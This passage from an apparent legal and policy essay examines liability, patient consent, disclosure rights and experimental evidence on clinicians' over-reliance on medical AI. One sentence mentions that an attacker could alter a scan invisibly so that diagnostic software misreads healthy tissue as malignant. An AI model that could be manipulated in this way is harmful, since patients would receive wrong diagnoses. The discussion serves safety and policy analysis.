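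The studies also do not show that fear of liability changes what doctors do. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software. They soon became comfortable overruling it and thought liability would be no more of a problem than before. This was a small group using one product, and they had not been through a lawsuit. American radiologists, who face juries, may have more reason to worry.

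### Whether a shield would weaken checking

Critics of a liability shield can argue that the threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to check the software's answer. If the radiologist knows that only the maker will pay for a missed cancer, she may accept that answer more readily, especially at the end of a long shift. The shield could then increase automation bias, though it was meant to protect her from the effects of opacity.

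In the earlier worked example, suppose a shield led clinicians to adopt 80% of useful corrections instead of 60%, but also to give up 60% of their own right answers instead of 30%. Overall accuracy would rise slightly, from 88.4% to 89.6%, because the tool is usually right. But in the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, clinicians would be right in only 32 instead of 56. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for patients whom the tool serves badly.

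It is unclear how much checking depends on liability. Employers and insurers usually pay the damages, and a doctor who cares about her patients, her reputation and her licence has other reasons to be careful. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians often feel responsible for harm even when the cause lies elsewhere in the system, and that some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress afterwards. The present rules may also lead a doctor to order a scan to protect herself instead of deciding whether the patient needs it.

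The American Medical Association's proposal would protect only doctors who use a product as intended, so its effect would depend largely on who defines the intended use. If the instructions require an independent reading, a radiologist who skips it should lose the protection. But a maker could also tell users to verify every output in ways that no busy department could manage. Almost every doctor would then depart from the instructions and lose the protection. Legislators could prevent this by requiring that the instructions be realistic for the setting where the maker sells the product.

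They could also follow the EU directive, which makes it easier to sue makers but does not give doctors immunity. A radiologist who ignored an obvious warning would remain liable, and the maker would be liable for a defect she could not have seen. California's vetoed AB 2575 took a similar approach to a clinician's failure to override a tool. Such rules would preserve doctors' incentive to check the tool but give them less relief than the American Medical Association wants, because patients could still sue them.

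## The case for informing patients and giving them rights

Damages come after an injury and cannot undo it, so a patient harmed by a wrong score lives with the result no matter who pays. Supporters of patients' rights therefore want patients to be told when AI has played a part in their care and what its limits are, and to be able to ask for reasons or for a human decision.

Patients may also have information that the tool lacks. The former smoker might remember that a scan at another hospital ten years ago showed the same spot. If he learns that the software never compared the two scans, he has a reason to mention the earlier one. But most of the argument rests on autonomy, the principle that people should decide what happens to their own bodies even if their involvement does not make the decision more accurate.

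### The material-risk test

The leading UK case on consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which often leads to a large baby. In a vaginal delivery she faced a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, against their own interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen severely injured the baby. The Supreme Court decided in Mrs Montgomery's favour.

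*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The *Bolam* test does not govern this question, so a doctor cannot defend her silence by showing that other responsible doctors would also have kept quiet. Whether a risk is material depends on the kind of harm, the hoped-for benefit and the alternatives, as well as on how likely the harm is.

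Suppose the radiologist thinks the former smoker's spot is a scar, the software scores it high, and the lung clinic recommends a needle biopsy, which can collapse a lung. A reasonable patient would probably want to know that the doctor and the software disagree, and that he could have a repeat scan in three months instead. He might care much less that software had measured a nodule if everyone agreed about it. On this reading, the use of AI is material when it makes the case for the biopsy stronger or weaker.

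Doctors have more discretion over which alternatives to mention. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a doctor may use professional judgement, tested under *Bolam*, to decide which treatments are reasonable options. By analogy, a hospital probably need not offer a reading without the software if responsible radiologists consider the software part of a proper reading.

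Consent law does little about omission errors. If the software misses a cancer and the radiologist reports a clear scan, nobody proposes a treatment, so the patient has nothing further to accept or refuse.

### Cohen's doubts about American law

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, examined whether American doctors must tell patients about AI. US states are roughly evenly divided between two standards. One requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose. The other resembles the test in *Montgomery* and goes back to *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon operated on a young man's back without telling him that the surgery could paralyse him. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

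Cohen imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate partly because an AI system advised it. He concludes that existing doctrine generally does not require her to mention the system. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and no court expects them to list these. He considers closer comparisons but finds none fully convincing. Patients have successfully sued when someone other than the agreed surgeon operated, but software that only advises has not replaced the doctor. Courts have also made doctors disclose financial interests that might distort their judgement, whereas hospitals ideally adopt AI to help the patient.

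Opacity does not by itself change Cohen's answer. Patients would want to know if their doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, because the doctor would have no reason to believe it. Cohen thinks opaque AI may be closer to aspirin, which doctors could trust without knowing how it worked. He is more concerned with whether the doctor has good grounds for trusting the tool, such as a regulator's review or trial results. This condition may be hard to meet, since Lin and colleagues found reported data from a randomised trial for very few of the devices they studied.

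He finds the case for disclosure stronger in a few situations:

- the patient asks about AI and the doctor gives a misleading answer;
- the system largely makes the decision, or a hospital or insurer makes it hard for the doctor to depart from its advice;
- the hospital uses it to save money at the possible expense of the patient's health; or
- the doctor lacks good grounds for believing that it works.

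Even then, claimants must prove that the undisclosed risk caused harm and that they, or a prudent person, would have chosen differently if told of it. Few patients could show that they would have refused a recommended operation solely because software had supported it. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still considered the law uncertain and proposed an approach based on shared decision-making between doctor and patient.

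### The argument that some AI risks require disclosure

The opposing argument rests on particular risks of opaque AI rather than a general duty to mention the technology. Clinicians must disclose a risk if it is serious and likely enough to matter to the patient. Supporters can point to at least three risks that may meet this test. An attacker could alter a scan in ways the human eye can't see, so that the software classifies healthy tissue as malignant. Unrepresentative training data could make a tool less accurate for some groups. A tool's prediction could also depend on something that is untrue of the patient, much as the pneumonia models' predictions for patients with asthma depended on their receiving intensive care.

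Patients may need a warning about bias in AI even though nobody expects doctors to warn them about their own biases. Patients already know that doctors are fallible but may think of a machine as neutral, so saying nothing could leave them with a false belief, which is a kind of automation bias. This argument depends on what patients believe about AI, and their views may have changed as more of them use chatbots that make obvious mistakes.

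The two positions partly overlap. A doctor might not have to mention routine use of the lung software but would still have to tell a patient with scarred lungs that its alerts are much less reliable for him, because this could easily affect whether he accepts a biopsy. The case for disclosing the risk of cyberattack is weaker, because a doctor can hardly estimate it and a patient can do little about it.

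However, doctors can only tell patients what they know themselves. Cohen points out that neither doctors nor hospitals could have known about the racial bias in the risk score based on health spending until researchers investigated it. He doubts that consent law is the right way to solve that problem and thinks review before a tool goes on sale is more promising. When a tool has a known limitation but is still better than the alternative, he sees some role for telling the patients affected by that limitation.

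### Candour after harm

In England, healthcare providers also have a statutory duty of candour under Regulation 20, made under the Health and Social Care Act 2008. After a notifiable safety incident, which broadly means unintended harm above a certain severity, the provider must give the patient a truthful account of the known facts and apologise.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opaque tools can prevent a hospital from giving a meaningful account of what went wrong. Its hypothetical patient is a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. Triage software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. The software relied heavily on heart rate, which her beta-blockers had kept down. Investigators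 cannot work out why it discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to reveal how the software weighs symptoms.

Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty. A doctor who misjudged the patient could at least answer questions about her reasoning, but the software's design makes similar questioning impossible. They think a meaningful explanation would identify the main features that drove the output, give the reasoning in medical terms, and include the tool's reliability for patients with similar symptoms. They do not ask for the network's weights. They would require such explanations for high-risk tools, such as those for emergency triage, but accept opacity in software that predicts missed appointments.

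Their argument is more persuasive as ethics than as an account of the legal duty. Regulation 20 concerns known facts, and Ibrahim and Hudson accept that it does not require certainty. The hospital could probably comply by telling the woman that the software had underrated her risk, that her beta-blockers may have caused the error, and that nobody could establish more. The vendor's secrecy is also part of the problem in their example, and the hospital could have addressed it in the purchase contract.

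Ibrahim and Hudson's proposal, like Berz's for post-deployment interpretability, depends on faithful explanations, which may not be available. A strict requirement could therefore keep an accurate tool out of emergency departments, where it might save more patients than it harms. Ibrahim and Hudson acknowledge this drawback and do not argue that every opaque tool is impermissible.

### When a score counts as a decision

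The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions in any field. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), it may apply even when a doctor has the final say.

The CJEU's *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

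The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

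This reasoning could also apply when a clinician merely confirms an output, although that is an inference from a judgment about credit. The lung software uses personal data to predict something about a patient's health, which fits the GDPR's definition of profiling. A recommendation for a biopsy, or a decision not to investigate, can affect the patient at least as much as the refusal of a loan. If the hospital's radiologists approve nearly every score without reading the scan, the hospital arguably draws strongly on the score, as the banks did. The score could then count as an automated decision even though a radiologist signed off on it.

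A hospital could reasonably reply that its radiologist has the scan and can form her own opinion, while the bank knew little about how the agency had reached its score. Her frequent agreement with the software would not prove that she relied on it, so a patient would need better evidence, such as the time stamps in the logs. Hospitals also often run such software themselves, so only one organisation may be responsible for the data. The gap between SCHUFA and the bank would then not arise in the same form, though the hospital might know just as little about how the tool works.

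If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would need a legal exception to use the score in this way. Contracts, legislation and explicit consent can ordinarily provide one, but using health data requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. If the hospital relied on consent, patients could demand human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. Most hospitals would presumably find it easier to make sure that a radiologist really reads the scan.

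The UK now has its own version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, and such decisions remain tightly limited when they use health data. A doctor's unthinking approval might therefore not count as meaningful human involvement in England either.

### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

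The organisation responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula or a detailed list of every step is not sufficient. The organisation must give an explanation even if the system is complex. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

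A hospital could meet this standard quite easily with a readable risk score. It might tell a patient that his age raised his score and that he would have fallen below the threshold if he were ten years younger. For an image network, a similar statement about the spot's ragged edge would meet the standard only if the edge had really influenced the score, because a plausible rationale that the network did not use would not describe the procedure "actually applied".

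However, EU law guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions. A patient might be able to claim it if the radiologist approved the score without looking at the scan, but not if the radiologist read the scan carefully. Even then, the patient could use the GDPR's general right of access to ask for a copy of his personal data, including a score stored in his record.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This clarification would probably matter little to hospitals, because the stricter limits on health data are in a separate paragraph. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the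 wider package of data protection changes. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations come next.

### The narrow reach of the AI Act's patient rights

Two rights in the EU AI Act sound as if they would help the former smoker. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists in making decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, neither right requires the decision to be solely automated.

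Both rights apply only to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most AI medical devices, including the lung software, are high-risk because they need outside assessment before sale, not because Annex III lists them, so neither right applies when the software is used to read the scan.

In healthcare, Annex III does cover systems for triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance. The woman in Ibrahim and Hudson's example could therefore benefit from both articles once the high-risk rules for these uses apply in December 2027. She could learn what part the software played in her long wait, though Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to know why it gave her a low score.

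This difference is hard to justify by the risk to patients, since a missed cancer can be as serious as a delay in emergency care. Legislators could remove the difference by extending both articles to medical devices that influence decisions about individual patients. Article 50 separately protects patients who use a chatbot by requiring the chatbot's provider to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

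### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a healthcare provider uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message, or if the message concerns only administrative matters such as scheduling or billing.

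Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in care itself. Since September 2025, SB 1188 has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records that the AI creates. HB 149, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a health service or treatment by the date they first provide it, or in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Both laws require disclosure even when a human reviews the AI's output.

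The laws would treat some common uses as follows:

| Use of AI | California's AB 3030 | Texas laws |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores a lung scan and the radiologist decides | No notice | Notice |
| AI drafts a letter about the results and a doctor reviews it | No notice | Probably notice |
| AI sends the letter without clinical review | Notice and contact details | Notice |
| AI sends a routine appointment reminder | No notice | Unclear |

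California's exemption makes sense if the notice exists mainly to protect patients from unchecked errors. It also gives hospitals a reason to have someone read each message. However, a doctor who skims a fluent draft may miss a mistake that the notice would have prompted the patient to look for. The exemption is harder to defend on grounds of autonomy, since a patient may want to know that AI was used even if a doctor has checked its work.

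The Texas laws come closer to meeting that wish, but patients may learn very little from them. A provider must disclose that it uses AI, but not how accurate the tool is or whether the doctor agreed with it. A sentence in the admission papers might be enough to comply. The former smoker would learn that AI had been involved without learning that his radiologist had doubted its score.

### Whether notices help patients

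Critics object that notices take up patients' attention without making care safer. Cohen cites research showing that most patients do not understand the information they receive, even after careful explanation, and that many who do understand it are reluctant to use it in their decisions. If nearly every appointment involves AI, patients will soon learn nothing from a notice at each one. A notice could also frighten patients away from useful tools. If a tool makes doctors more accurate overall, a patient who insists on an unaided doctor usually accepts a higher risk of error.

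The Supreme Court considered similar objections in *Montgomery*: that some patients would rather trust their doctor, that consultations are short, and that a duty to discuss risks may encourage defensive medicine and lawsuits. The court replied that patients may decline the information, and that a legal duty makes even hurried doctors discuss the risks. Its more fundamental answer was that respect for patients' dignity requires the discussion. Patients can have a right to know something relevant to their choice even if knowing it does not improve their health.

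This reply supports some kinds of disclosure better than others. The court also said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. A short conversation about the disagreement over the spot would respect the former smoker's autonomy much more than a page about neural networks. Cohen suggests that a duty to disclose could also influence how doctors and hospitals use AI, even if patients do not understand what they hear. For example, a hospital that must tell patients about its software's poor results in scarred lungs has an extra reason to look for a better product.

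Autonomy is a weaker argument for a general right to care without AI. Cohen sees no plausible right to a diagnostic method once a better one has replaced it. A right to have a human reconsider a disputed result is easier to defend. For example, if the former smoker remembers having an earlier scan, he needs someone who will obtain it, compare the two images and change the recommendation if the spot has not grown.

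## Whether explanations, warnings and training reduce over-reliance

A doctor's second look at a disputed result helps the patient only if the doctor can resist the tool's answer. Much of the law described so far assumes that doctors can do so if they are given an explanation, a warning or some training. Researchers have tested all three remedies, as well as changes to when doctors see a tool's output. The effects were weaker than the law assumes, and many studies do not report how often clinicians followed the tool when it was wrong, which is the most important figure.

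### Three effects that an average can merge

A remedy can make clinicians follow wrong advice less, follow right advice more, or follow all advice less. The earlier worked example, in which the tool was right in 90% of 1,000 cases, shows why the difference matters. Different remedies might change its figures as follows:

| Effect of the remedy | Useful corrections adopted | Right answers given up | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the tool is wrong |
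|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 88.4% | 56% |
| Wrong advice followed less | 60% | 15% | 89.6% | 68% |
| Right advice followed more | 80% | 30% | 92.0% | 56% |
| All advice followed less | 30% | 15% | 84.2% | 68% |

The remedy with the best overall accuracy does not reduce over-reliance. When the tool is wrong, general distrust protects patients as well as the selective remedy does, but it loses 54 corrections to prevent 12 new errors.

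Some studies can't distinguish these effects. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave clinicians only correct advice, so it could not have detected over-reliance.

Distrust is also a risk. In a randomised study described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI model that had a higher AUC than 78% of them. The model did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. A remedy that made them more suspicious of the model would probably have made this problem worse.

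### Heat maps

The Cures Act exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

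They diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Their accuracy changed from the 73% baseline by these amounts:

| Source of the predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
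|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models whose heat maps showed the bias to anyone who could interpret them. One model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, and its map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

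When the AI's advice was biased, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. This evidence counts against any legal duty that treats a heat map as protection from over-reliance.

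### Written reasons and citations

Language models can give reasons in words, which are easier to read than a coloured image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The first group worked alone, the second saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, the third saw its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw its answer with a step-by-step rationale.

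Radiologists who saw the rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only an answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model do not clearly support this:

| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Agreement when its diagnosis was right | Agreement when its diagnosis was wrong |
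|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw the model's rationale agreed with its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only its answer. They agreed more often with its right diagnoses, even when the rationale contained mistakes, so the rationale seems to have persuaded them more than it helped them check. The model was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The rationale still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the model's correctness, but it had no significant advantage in cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format.

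In this experiment, radiologists followed the first item of a wrong list more than twice as often as they followed a wrong single answer. The true gap may be smaller, because the formats were wrong on partly different cases, but the finding doesn't support the view the FDA held in 2022 that people are less critical of a single answer than of a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital can't find the safest one by asking its staff.

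Citations also make physicians more likely to accept an assistant's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were wrong and the assistant was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of decisions if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. They had some reason to trust the citations, since the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But as described earlier, physicians usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

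Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians rated the citations after seeing the assistant's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously, so the link between citations and over-reliance is less certain than the percentages suggest. However, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study with a similar result. In that study, explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

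*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, they lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, which is the effect supporters of disclosure would hope for.

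One likely reason for the mixed results is that some explanations save more work than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The FDA's kidney guideline tool meets this condition, because a doctor can compare a patient's record with a guideline much faster than she could search the guidelines herself. A heat map on a lung scan does not, because she still has to read the scan to check the answer.

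The evidence therefore doesn't support a general duty to explain each output as a safeguard against over-reliance. It modestly supports a narrower duty to present the basis of a recommendation in a form clinicians can check quickly. None of these experiments tested the disclosure of known limits, such as a high error rate in scarred lungs, so they leave most of Article 13 of the AI Act untested.

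### Warnings and displayed confidence

A maker might try to meet the awareness duty in Article 14 of the AI Act with an on-screen warning, but a warning did not stop students in a study by Lyell and colleagues from following many wrong alerts. People may also accept a recommendation despite doubting it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the right ones.

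A more specific signal may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with some training in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a score for each recommendation, shown in red, amber or green. The score was based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

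Physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few encouraging results for any remedy, but it does not show which addition helped. The score also averages cases with right and wrong advice, so physicians may have rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both.

The traffic light also showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, which neither a general warning nor the original recommendation did. It would fail if the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, because physicians would then see a reassuring colour beside a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues reviewed two studies of displayed certainty, and one found this kind of risk. The display improved performance overall, but performance fell when the tool showed high certainty.

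General accuracy figures may not encourage caution either. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians trusted a tool more after learning how well it had performed. That helps if they had trusted it too little, but a warning is meant to make them more cautious.

The evidence counts against a law that treats a general warning as sufficient. Case-by-case confidence signals deserve further testing, but one positive trial with 72 physicians is not enough to justify requiring them, especially because a poorly calibrated signal could do harm.

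### Training in AI literacy

The AI Act relies on training in both the general duty on AI literacy and the hospital's duty to choose trained overseers. The most relevant experiment is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, probably more than most hospitals would offer, in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

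The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other 22. Three physician reviewers, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

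| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (plausible range −8.3 to −19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (plausible range −10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the fall may have been larger among those who read the wrong advice.

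The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by errors in AI advice, even when they were free to ignore the advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure automation bias, not to evaluate the course.

The study also had no group without AI. The physicians who received errors got three pieces of bad advice in place of three good ones, so part of the difference between the groups may come from missing the good advice. An unaided group would have shown whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than having none.

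Other evidence on training is sparse. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which knowledge of AI had no effect on decisions and another in which it was associated with worse ones. In a third, an educational session did not change clinicians' trust. None of the studies they reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their own performance with the tool, a serious gap because people usually learn to judge a source by finding out when it was wrong. Practice on cases with planted errors, followed by the right answers, might work better than lectures. Medical schools are starting to try related methods. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then did an exercise using a chatbot.

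There is too little evidence to support or reject a duty to train clinicians against automation bias, but enough to show that a hospital should not rely on training alone. The case for teaching staff the limits of a particular product is stronger, because they cannot work those out from a general understanding of automation bias.

### Answering before seeing the tool's answer

One way to implement Article 14 is to have the radiologist record her own reading before the software shows its score. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes this method as a way to reduce automation bias. The clinician records an opinion, sees the AI's, and then records whether she has changed her mind. If the two opinions conflict, she notices at once, whereas a clinician who sees the score first may never fully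 form her own view. The record would also help a patient, a court or the tool's maker find out what went wrong.

The drawback, according to the same guidance, is that clinicians may wrongly reject advice that arrives after they have made up their minds. Some evidence supports this. The only study in Jackson and colleagues' review that tested the order found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little benefit. If the tool is usually right, a method that makes clinicians stick to their own answers can protect patients from the tool's errors but still reduce overall accuracy.

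Committing first doesn't prevent over-reliance either, since Rosbach's pathologists and Chanda's physicians did so and still abandoned some right answers.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial that compared the two orders directly among US doctors in internal and family medicine. In one group, doctors saw an assessment from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. In the other, doctors answered first, and the model then listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion. Bokov and colleagues report that both arrangements improved on conventional resources. The trial tested more than order, because doctors who answered first always received the comparison, while the others could choose whether to see it.

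The evidence is too thin for a law that prescribes whether doctors should give their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's. The better order may also depend on the task. For a screening scan, where the radiologist has time and a missed cancer could do serious harm, having the radiologist answer first seems a reasonable precaution. In an emergency, holding back a stroke alert until a doctor has written down her opinion could delay treatment.

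### Second readers and forced checks

Another safeguard is a second reader. Breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with a further review if they disagree. Health Education England argues that AI will distort such readings less if the radiologists reach their conclusions independently of the AI. If two readers each independently followed 30% of the software's wrong answers, both would follow only 9%. In practice, a convincing error is likely to mislead both, and a second reader who can see the first reader's marks may also defer to those marks.

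In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women with a first reader's marks already on them. The radiologists knew whether the marks came from a person or from AI for half of the cases, but not for the other half. Comparing the halves can distinguish deference to AI from deference to any earlier reader. Adding a second radiologist roughly doubles the reading time, which many hospitals cannot spare. There is still too little evidence that second readers reduce over-reliance on AI in particular to justify requiring that extra time by law.

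A cheaper method is to make the same clinician stop and think, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. The software can delay its answer, for example, or ask the user why the answer might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier research in which these functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The most effective ones were also those that users tended to find frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

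The benefit may not carry over to clinical judgement. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants. The methods did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most. Chanda's study also included a forced check, the requirement to assess every citation, but it did not prevent over-reliance.

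Checks take up clinicians' time as well as annoying them. In the worked example, a 30-second check on all 1,000 cases would take a little over eight hours. If it halved the 24 new errors without losing any useful corrections, that would be about 42 minutes of a clinician's time for each error avoided. If clinicians had already recorded their own answers, the software could ask for a check only in the 260 cases of disagreement, and the time per error avoided would fall to about 11 minutes. That would be a short time to spend on preventing a missed cancer. But clinicians who find a prompt tiresome may learn to click through it, and then it takes up time without preventing errors.

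The research is more consistent with letting a maker or hospital choose a method, and requiring it to show that the method works with its own users, than with a uniform duty to force checks, which the research does not support.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would randomly assign clinicians to work without the tool, with its plain output, or with its output and one remedy. The remedies would include a faithful explanation, a confidence signal, training with feedback, and having clinicians answer before they see the output. The trial would need to include both trained and untrained clinicians. To test citations, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only concern the same topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Another group could receive the same advice presented as a colleague's,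 to show how much of the effect is specific to machines. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* made a similar comparison between AI advice and information from human peers among intensive care doctors.

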